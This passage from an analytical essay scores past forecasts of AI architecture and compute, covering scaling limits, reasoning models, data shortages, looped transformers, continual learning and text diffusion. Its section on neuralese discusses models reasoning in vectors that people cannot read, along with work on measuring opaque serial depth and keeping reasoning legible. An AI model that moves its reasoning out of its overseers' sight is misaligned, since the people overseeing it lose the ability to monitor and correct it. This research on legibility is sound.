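| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Runs of at most nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

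Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training required 27 megawatts. A 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower numerical precision by a factor of 2, and spreading the work over 3 times as many days by a factor of 3. Together these would cut power by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

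The range for data is the widest, partly because nobody knows how far images and video can make up for a shortage of text. Latency sets a limit because each batch of training data must be finished before the next one starts, and signals between chips take time in every layer, a delay that extra chips cannot remove. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns.

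By late 2026 the forecast was roughly on course. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs in late 2029. Epoch AI assumed that factories would make 30–100% more AI chips each year and that each chip would be 44% faster, so new computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. It puts the current figure at 2.5, which is within that range. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents. If it keeps tripling each year, it will pass 100 million in 2027. Epoch AI thought the 2030 run would need roughly that global supply, assuming one developer could obtain a fifth of it.

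Construction has also gone faster than some analysts expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site.

Companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2026 runs kept pace with earlier growth. About a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 came from longer runs. Their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth in computation.

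### Physical limits and budget limits

An analyst can check a physical limit against what already exists or is being built. According to Epoch AI, a transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years to complete, a new transformer can take two years to arrive, and makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold nearly all their output until 2026. A company that doubles its budget today cannot have twice as many power lines next year. Physical limits therefore help a forecaster estimate how far scaling can go in the next few years.

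The people who set AI budgets respond to the same progress that forecasters are trying to predict. Investors may pay for a model ten times as large if the last one was good, or stop spending long before any calculated ceiling if it disappointed them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend. Past spending is a poor guide to these decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that in 2025 Epoch AI projected a cost of $200 billion and a power need of 9 gigawatts for the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030. Carey had treated the same sum as the most that a superpower could spend.

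The distinction between physical limits and cost limits weakens over longer periods, because enough money can overcome many physical limits. Epoch AI estimated that building and running power plants for the chips would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Latency is harder to overcome with money, though different network layouts would reduce it.

Neither kind of limit indicates which architecture developers would adopt. The 24-fold reduction in power in Epoch AI's calculation comes from better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs, none of which requires changing the model's architecture.

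### Score

The three cost forecasts each get half a point for naming cost as the bottleneck. Cost does shape how developers build models, but growth slowed while a training run still cost only a few million dollars. The forecasts by Thompson and colleagues and by Lohn and Musser each get half a point for direction, because developers became more efficient but didn't give up on scale. Lohn and Musser also named mixtures of experts as one way forward, though they doubted that these could match the best dense models. Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's each get half a point for the date, because growth slowed within the time limits they set, but the money had not run out.

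| Point | Carey, 2018 | Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | ½ | ½ | ½ | open |
| Direction | 0 | ½ | ½ | open |
| Design | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Date | ½ | 0 | ½ | open |
| Effect on capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | open |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | at most 4 |

Three of Epoch AI's points are still unresolved: whether developers will train models with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs by the end of 2030, whether power will be what holds them back, and whether the resulting models will improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2.

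## Reasoning models and the turn to inference compute

While forecasters were asking how long developers could afford to train larger models, OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model writes out hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before it answers, so it does far more computation per question. Developers call such systems reasoning models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

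Reasoning models changed how developers train and run models but left the transformer in place. DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. It trained R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, changing only the values of the parameters. The two models have the same arrangement of layers, experts and attention heads, so an observer who tracked only architectures would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

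### Training a model to write longer working

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any human-written solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final result with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, as did putting the working between the right markers. Training then adjusted the parameters according to each answer's advantage:

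advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16 answers) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to produce reasoning like that in the four correct answers. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

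The method therefore requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. R1-Zero initially scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The chance is only 1.6% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time.

By the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each question. Its answers also grew steadily longer during training, though DeepSeek did not reward length. When DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, answer lengths and scores both jumped. R1-Zero's reasoning was sometimes hard to read or mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1, the version for general use.

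Latent attention, which was designed to save memory, later helped make the long answers of reasoning models practical. In DeepSeek-V3, the KV cache for an answer of 32,768 tokens takes up about 2.3 gigabytes, compared with 131 gigabytes if the model stored full keys and values.

### The gains in mathematics and coding

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, a leading model OpenAI had released four months earlier. The table gives its results for a single answer per question, except for the Codeforces rating, which comes from simulated programming contests with up to ten submissions per problem.

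| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% on the AIME, so OpenAI's baseline is slightly uncertain, but the gap between the two models' scores is far larger than that uncertainty. The gains were uneven. People who compared answers to open-ended requests did not prefer an early version of o1 on some language tasks, and ARC Prize, which runs a competition on abstract visual puzzles, found only modest scores on its own test.

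It is hard to tell how far these results exceeded expectations, because the published forecasts discussed below give no mathematics or coding scores to compare directly with o1's. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), published nine months before o1, observed that the forecasting literature had paid little attention to techniques that improve a model after its initial training. According to Epoch AI's summary, it estimated that some of these techniques improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost. A reader could have inferred that large gains were available, but not that a score on the AIME would rise from about 10% to 74%.

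### Exchanging training for search

Researchers had measured the value of extra inference compute years earlier, in board games. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks used the AlphaZero method, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, so Jones could spend more compute on training or on searching before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

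Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

The exchange rate also determines when it pays to search longer. Suppose that one model costs 1,000,000 units of computation to train and 1 unit per answer, while an equally good one costs 100,000 to train and 15 per answer. For n answers, their total costs are

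1,000,000 + n and 100,000 + 15n

and these are equal when n is about 64,000.

| Answers | Total cost, more training | Total cost, more search |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.01 million | 0.25 million |
| 64,000 | 1.06 million | 1.06 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | 15.1 million |
| 1 billion | 1,001 million | 15,000 million |

The more users a company has, the more it should train its models and the less it should rely on search at inference. OpenAI had very many users, so this calculation alone would have given it a reason to avoid long reasoning at inference.

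*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 28 July 2023) extended the analysis to other techniques. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that for most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could substitute for a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute could substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase. They expected the largest tradeoffs in areas such as coding and formal mathematics, where a program can easily check each answer and 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute might substitute for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

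Even in Hex, the rate at which search could replace training wasn't constant. In a repeat of Jones's experiment, weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while nearly perfect players needed only about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut.

A later comparison of language models by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, came close to Jones's figure of 15. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that one model needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a model trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million to match it. MIRI describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but its figures give a ratio of 14.4. The resemblance to Jones's figure may be a coincidence, because he counted computation and MIRI counted tokens, and a smaller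 model uses less computation per token.

### Why cheap answers seemed more likely

Villalobos and Atkinson argued that extra inference compute should make it possible to match, at least on some tasks, a model larger than any in existence. This conclusion would have been useful to anyone forecasting o1. The gain could equal that from about 100 times as much training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A developer who cannot train a model that large has no cheaper way to get the same answer, so the break-even calculation above no longer applies.

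But they also expected companies to minimise the computation used by models for the public. They estimated that serving 300 million people 1,000 tokens each a day for a year would cost about ten times as much as training a model of GPT-3's size. They therefore predicted that more capable versions would exist but "won't be available at scale". OpenAI, however, released an early version of o1 to ChatGPT users on the day it announced the model.

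The error resembles the one in the forecasts about training budgets. Villalobos and Atkinson considered the cost of answering the same questions with more computation, but better answers can also be worth more to users. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent. Even if reasoning made it 50 times as expensive, it would cost less than 50 cents, a small sum for fixing a serious bug.

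They also found too little data to measure how the benefits of chain of thought, the technique that mattered most, grow with more computation. In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and they treated this as something a developer either used or did not use. Reinforcement learning later let developers vary how much a model writes before answering over a wide range, and OpenAI's charts show o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of computation in both training and use.

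### The forecast shortage of text

The limited supply of training data also seemed to require a change of method. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the world had 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully selected web pages. The largest training set then contained about 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. The paper concluded that developers would probably exhaust the high-quality text before 2026 and the lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

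In June 2024, three months before o1, the revised *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Its new forecast was that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Researchers had meanwhile found that well-filtered web text could work better than hand-picked collections, so the narrow category of high-quality text mattered less. The revision also allowed for training on the same text several times.

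Simple arithmetic reproduces the new date. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years, around the end of 2027. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 12 trillion words, which is already within the first forecast's 2022 estimate for all high-quality text. Developers had collected roughly as much text as the researchers thought would exhaust the supply, but they did so by drawing on a wider range of text.

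Developers could have responded to a shortage of text in several ways. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues mention synthetic data (text written by models), training on images and other media, and methods that learn more from less data. In the revision, they add private data and learning from interaction with the real world. They consider synthetic data especially promising in mathematics, programming and games, because a program can check the results. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in a similar way, using the model's own checked answers. But Villalobos and colleagues don't propose in either version that a model should spend longer on each question.

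Villalobos led the two data forecasts and the 2023 report on inference compute. By the time of the revised forecast, he had studied both the data shortage and the tradeoff between training and inference compute, but he didn't combine them in it. If longer reasoning had followed naturally from the data constraint, he would have been unusually well placed to notice.

Another possible response to rising costs was to train smaller models on more text, but this conflicts with the need to save data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training models on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would exhaust the stock of text a year earlier. Cost and data scarcity therefore favoured different changes, and developers pursued several at once. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's answers to train smaller models.

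There is also little public evidence that a data shortage led OpenAI to build o1. OpenAI described o1's training as "highly data-efficient" and said the limits on scaling it differed substantially from those on pre-training. These are advantages when text is scarce, but OpenAI did not present them as its reason for starting the project.

### Kokotajlo's account of 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, came closest among outsiders, though he was not mainly reasoning from constraints. In August 2021 he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. In the story, by 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and are "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". By "bureaucracy" he meant a system in which several uses of a model work together, each passing text to the next. Developers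 also train these systems by reinforcement learning.

A constraint does appear in the story. By 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use a large share of Nvidia's chips, so developers struggle to build bigger ones. In reality, training computation kept growing. But Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had mostly asked what the obvious next step would be with the technology already available. A model that writes text well could write notes that help it reach a better answer. He also said he was lucky to get the years right.

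The details were less accurate. In his entry for 2024, Kokotajlo described models that write notes to themselves but easily become distracted and end in gibberish, whereas OpenAI released o1 that September. He also expected developers to train the systems on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they mainly used mathematics, coding and web research.

Anyone scoring the essay should also consider how many statements it contains. The one about running models longer is impressive partly because readers now know to look for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay's accuracy but notes that US chip export restrictions came earlier than Kokotajlo expected and that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Kokotajlo warned when he wrote the essay that he had made up many details to complete the story.

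### What insiders knew

One reply is that people in the field expected reasoning models and only outsiders were surprised. The best example is Noam Brown, who later worked on o1 at OpenAI. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he built poker programs. According to the Stanford slides, research groups had been competing mainly by making their programs larger. In 2015 his team's program, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. Its successor, Libratus, planned during play and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown describes in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*.

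Brown applied this lesson to language models while he was at Meta's research laboratory, before he joined OpenAI. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, he observed that developers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed". The interview is better evidence of foresight than the slides, which date from after o1's success. He identified a neglected use of computation that he had seen work in another field, though he presented its use in language models as an open question.

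On the day OpenAI announced o1, van Doorn (2024) started a discussion titled *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* among users of Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs. Within minutes, Jason Rute replied that OpenAI's approach resembled methods that already worked for formal theorem proving, which combine search with reinforcement learning. A month earlier, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, had reported that extra computation at the time of use could help a small language model beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model already sometimes solved.

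Much of the idea was therefore public. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's interview page, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, calls combining language models with the reinforcement learning used in Go a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. But predicting when any of them would achieve it required knowing whether training could make long step-by-step reasoning reliable in a general model, and the best evidence was in OpenAI's unpublished experiments.

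The timing was hard to predict even for someone who understood the method. According to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown believes reasoning models could only have worked after GPT-4. The calculation for R1-Zero suggests why, since reinforcement learning has very little to reward when a model almost never succeeds. An outsider in 2021 could have known about search in games and the price of computation, but not how good a language model had to be before the method would work.

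Private knowledge thus gives insiders an advantage mainly in predicting the design and the date. Outsiders can partly compensate by following what researchers publish and where they work, but they can't easily tell a project that is about to succeed from one that a laboratory will quietly abandon, because the decisive results may be unpublished in both cases.

### Score

Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference compute, and Brown raised a research question, so neither made a forecast that fits the five points. The table gives scores for Kokotajlo's story, the 2023 report on inference compute and the first data forecast.

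| Point | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Larger models become too hard to train: ½ | Training compute limits capability: ½ | High-quality text runs out: ½ |
| Direction | Models run longer before answering: 1 | More inference compute, but not for the public: ½ | New data sources and greater data efficiency: ½ |
| Design | Several model calls trained together, mainly on games: ½ | Chain of thought, as one of several techniques: ½ | None: 0 |
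| Date | 2025, when the approach spread: 1 | None: 0 | Before 2026 for the shortage, none for a new method: 0 |
| Effect on capability | Better agents and assistants, with no forecast for mathematics: ½ | Largest gains in step-by-step and easily checked tasks: 1 | None: 0 |
| Total | 3½ | 2½ | 1 |

Kokotajlo's total is as high as Dean's for the mixture of experts, and he had no laboratory to make his forecast come true. But his score depends on picking out one part of a long story. None of the three forecasts earned a full point for identifying the bottleneck.

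## Forecasts on record about latent reasoning, continual learning and text diffusion

Kokotajlo's 2021 story became well known because part of it came true, while similar stories that failed are harder to find. Forecasts are a better test when they are chosen before their outcomes are known, because nobody can pick only the successes. The forecasts below, about how models reason, learn and write text, were still at least partly unresolved in late 2026.

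### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month. In the scenario's March 2027, the company's newest model begins to reason partly in "neuralese", long lists of numbers (vectors) that it passes back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Alongside the story, *AI 2027* forecasts that by April 2027 the benefits of neuralese will compare much better with its drawbacks.

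The constraint is how little information a token carries. A transformer passes its results upwards through its layers, and attention lets it consult earlier tokens, but what the top layers work out can return to the bottom layers only through the token the model writes. Any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must therefore go through text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most

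log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits

which is about the size of a single number inside the model. Between layers, the model passes thousands of such numbers. With 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, that is 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as a token. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the potential gain at more than 1,000 times. These figures describe capacity, though, and a model might use only a small part of it.

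Slow training has held neuralese back. Each position depends on the vector from the previous one, so pre-training on a text of 8,192 tokens takes 8,192 passes in a row, as it would in a recurrent network. The parallel scan doesn't help, because the vector has to go through all the layers again at every step.

Neuralese would cause much less extra delay during reinforcement learning, because a model in this stage already writes its answers one token at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning and other late stages to take up a larger share of training, and techniques to improve. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes another obstacle in *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and they have no such examples of neuralese to imitate.

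### Published designs for latent reasoning

Meta researchers had already built a version of neuralese in 2024. Their system, Coconut, uses the vector from the model's last layer as the next input, without choosing a token. According to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), such a vector can hold several possible lines of reasoning at once, so the model can explore them in parallel before it produces text.

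The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 still writes tokens but combines each one with the previous token's final vector. Raschka reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* that a 1-billion-parameter model using this method wrote shorter reasoning for mathematics problems without losing accuracy. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions.

Larger experiments have mostly used looped transformers, which send each token through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. It does as much arithmetic as a 44-layer model and needs as large a KV cache, but it stores the parameters of only 22 layers. The loop runs within a single token and passes no extra vector to the next one, so training can still process the whole text in parallel. Looping thus avoids the main drawback of neuralese,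 but it doesn't allow the unlimited chain of hidden reasoning that made neuralese attractive.

| Looped model | Parameters | Passes through the shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 2025 | 3.5 billion | about 32 in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro, 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2, July 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie, July 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 |
| SMELT, September 2026 | up to 54 billion | 2 |

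The Loopie figures come from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post whose writer had an AI model summarise the literature. The post observes that loop counts in the larger experiments have fallen since Huginn, and the other rows fit this. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only a small gain, slowed training and made it less stable. In another experiment, looping improved multi-step mathematics but did not increase how much information a model could store, which may explain why the benefit is limited.

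Estimates of the savings vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The SMELT researchers compared models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size, and estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training computation. Their comparison is more informative because looping by itself reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation.

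Some of this research is also relevant to Erdil's forecast that models would use more computation on some tokens than on others. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, has a router that sends each token through the shared layers one, two or three times. It did worse than ordinary transformers at the smallest size tested, but matched and often beat them at larger sizes. Universal Transformers had explored the same idea in 2018, so the direction Erdil forecast was not new either.

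### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built looping into GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the "depth of the computation graph" in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, though not officially confirmed, and points out that Pachocki's statement about depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

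There is much less evidence for the rumours about Claude Mythos. Çelebi (2026) reports that Anthropic has published no technical paper on the model, and that a programmer, Kye Gomez, wrote OpenMythos as his guess at its design. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) quotes Gomez as leaving open "whether or not Mythos is actually" looped.

If Astra is looped, does it fulfil the forecast? Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to decide. It measures the longest chain of calculations that a system can do without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly

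depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 120 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 11,160. Sixty layers used twice give the same result. But a model that carries its own vectors through 1,000 tokens has a depth of about 11 million. In the forecast's sense, neuralese makes depth grow with the number of tokens, while looping multiplies it by a fixed number. On Pachocki's account, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer.

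A user's experiment in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* complicates this. The user prevented several OpenAI models from writing out their reasoning and estimated the length of task that each could complete half the time. Astra's tasks were about four times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The gap with GPT-4 is surprising if Astra is at most twice as deep. But better training could also explain it, and the user concedes that the result proves nothing by itself.

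The forecast would be clearly right if the developer of a leading model confirmed by April 2027 that the model passes vectors from token to token while it reasons. Kokotajlo and his co-writers also listed other outcomes that would fit their story equally well, such as models reasoning in an artificial language that people can't read. Those outcomes should not count, because they would not ease the limit the forecast starts from.

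Other forecasters were divided. In August 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* (2025) was 19 June 2027, from only 13 forecasters. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts instead that language models will still reason in text. The scenario's dates may also be too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress has run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would take about 35, which puts neuralese in early 2028. Kokotajlo is urging OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, and his warnings may help prevent the shift to neuralese that the scenario forecasts.

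### Continual learning as the next step

Human employees become more useful over months as they learn how their workplace operates. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while customers use it, so it starts each new job with only its developer's training and what fits in the prompt. In June 2025 Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Pope, argued that this limits the economic value of AI workers and that continual learning is therefore the main capability they lack. Altman's forecast of "infinite, perfect memory" reflects a similar view of what is missing.

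The economic argument is plausible, but it covers only what customers would pay for, not how to build it. An engineer in 2019 could write down a formula for the KV cache and see which factors they might reduce. There is no comparable formula for learning on the job, which at least three very different mechanisms could provide.

The simplest method is for the model to keep written notes and reread them. This needs no new architecture, but the notes take up memory. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, a million tokens of notes would take about 70 gigabytes for each customer. A model could instead store its memories as vectors, which would be more compact, but people couldn't read them. In *AI 2027*, agents have such memory banks, some shared across a company or profession.

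The third mechanism is to keep training the model's parameters. If every customer had a separately trained copy of DeepSeek-V3, the provider would have to store 671 gigabytes for each and could no longer batch requests from many customers to share the cost of reading the parameters. Small add-on sets of parameters would reduce this cost but might limit what the model can learn. A single model that learns from all its customers keeps the savings from batching but could leak one company's secrets to another.

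Further training also tends to make neural networks forget older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary office work often lacks the clear right answers that made reinforcement learning effective in mathematics. Strong demand gives developers a reason to work on these problems, but it was equally strong before anyone had a solution, so forecasters can't use it to predict when one will arrive.

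*AI 2027* makes a more specific forecast. In January 2027, its fictional company trains its model almost continuously and updates the parameters every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Outsiders might never learn of such updates if a company used the model only internally. The forecast also describes a single central model, which would not necessarily learn the habits of a particular workplace as it improved.

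The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) provides a better test of what Patel had in mind. It forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks, for example from 40% to 20%, after a month of working for customers, with no upgrade to the underlying model. Because the tasks must be new, an agent could not pass by memorising old answers. But it could pass by keeping good notes, so success would confirm the capability without showing that the architecture had changed. The forecast was still open when the report appeared.

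### Text diffusion and the cost of one token at a time

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate tokens one at a time, each based on all the previous ones. Each token requires another pass through the model, and when the chip is serving a single user, it spends most of that pass reading parameters from memory. A diffusion model instead starts with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and improves all of them together over several passes.

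The roofline model shows when this helps. Suppose a model stores one byte per parameter and runs on the TPU v5e. The chip can perform about 240 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, and each token requires 2 FLOPs per parameter, so the chip can process about 120 tokens in the time it takes to read the parameters once. Suppose also that a diffusion model finishes a block of 120 tokens in eight passes. If we ignore the cache, the two methods compare as follows for a 960-token answer.

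| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model | 960 | 64 |
| Tokens processed per pass | 1 | 120 |
| Total token calculations | 960 | 7,680 |

For one user, diffusion would be 15 times as fast, because both kinds of pass take about as long as reading the parameters. But it does eight times as much arithmetic. A provider that already fills its chips by serving thousands of users at once has no spare computing capacity, so diffusion could cost it more per answer. The cost argument for diffusion is therefore strongest for fast premium services and models on personal devices, and weak for the large shared systems that handle most traffic.

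Developers can also speed up generation by having a draft model propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. This uses the same idle arithmetic capacity and keeps the main model autoregressive, much as FlashAttention relieved a memory limit without replacing attention.

The published speed and quality results for text diffusion are promising but come from different systems. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a speed of 1,479 tokens per second for Google's Gemini Diffusion. Pope's estimate of 20 milliseconds per step implies about 50 tokens per second for one user of a large autoregressive model, though the models may differ greatly in size. For quality, Dubach cites LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that matches Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. LLaDA also beat GPT-4o on reversal tasks, in which a model that has learned a statement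 in one order must complete it in the other. Neither result shows that a diffusion model can be as fast as Gemini Diffusion and also match the best autoregressive models. Google has since added a diffusion version, DiffusionGemma, to its line of open models, and a June 2026 paper examined how transparent its reasoning is.

Dubach cautiously forecasts that inference costs would change completely if parallel generation worked reliably at scale, and that diffusion may become one component among several. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* has firmer criteria, requiring that by the end of 2026 a model differ meaningfully from an autoregressive transformer, be significantly better in some important respect, and be about as good at most other tasks. Diffusion models count as different, but another change like the mixture of experts would not. Matching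 an 8-billion-parameter model falls well short of the third condition. Traders put the chance at 39% in September 2025, though only six had taken part.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has a more basic objection to writing one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

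P = (1 − e)ⁿ

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer.

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun concluded from this that better training would not be enough and that autoregressive models needed a major redesign. The arithmetic is correct, and some evidence fits it. Dubach cites research by Dziri and colleagues in which transformers' accuracy fell exponentially as tasks became more complex, and GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

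Critics reject the assumption that errors are independent and permanent. A model that has made a mistake can notice it and go back, as reasoning models often do. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong returns to a correct path. The probability of being on course then follows

P(n + 1) = (1 − e) × P(n) + r × (1 − P(n))

and settles at r ÷ (r + e). With e = 1% and r = 10%, it settles at 91%, however long the answer is. With r = 0, the equation becomes LeCun's. This is still a crude model, since real mistakes differ in how easily a model can find them, but it shows that the exponential collapse comes from assuming that no error is ever corrected.

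Reasoning models are also evidence against a constant error rate. OpenAI's o1 became more accurate when it used more computation per question, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored higher as its answers grew longer. If e were fixed, LeCun's formula would predict that longer reasoning made both models less accurate. Training can also reduce e. Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of success when n is about 0.69 ÷ e, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. *AI 2027* cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the length of coding tasks that AI systems could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

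The argument still partly applies to agents that act in the world, because they can't take back a deleted database or a sent email. If one action in 10,000 causes irreparable harm, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 actions safely and a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. But any system that makes mistakes has this problem, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

LeCun still thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He favours world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions in an internal representation. His position doesn't depend on the formula, so it could be right even though the formula describes current models poorly.

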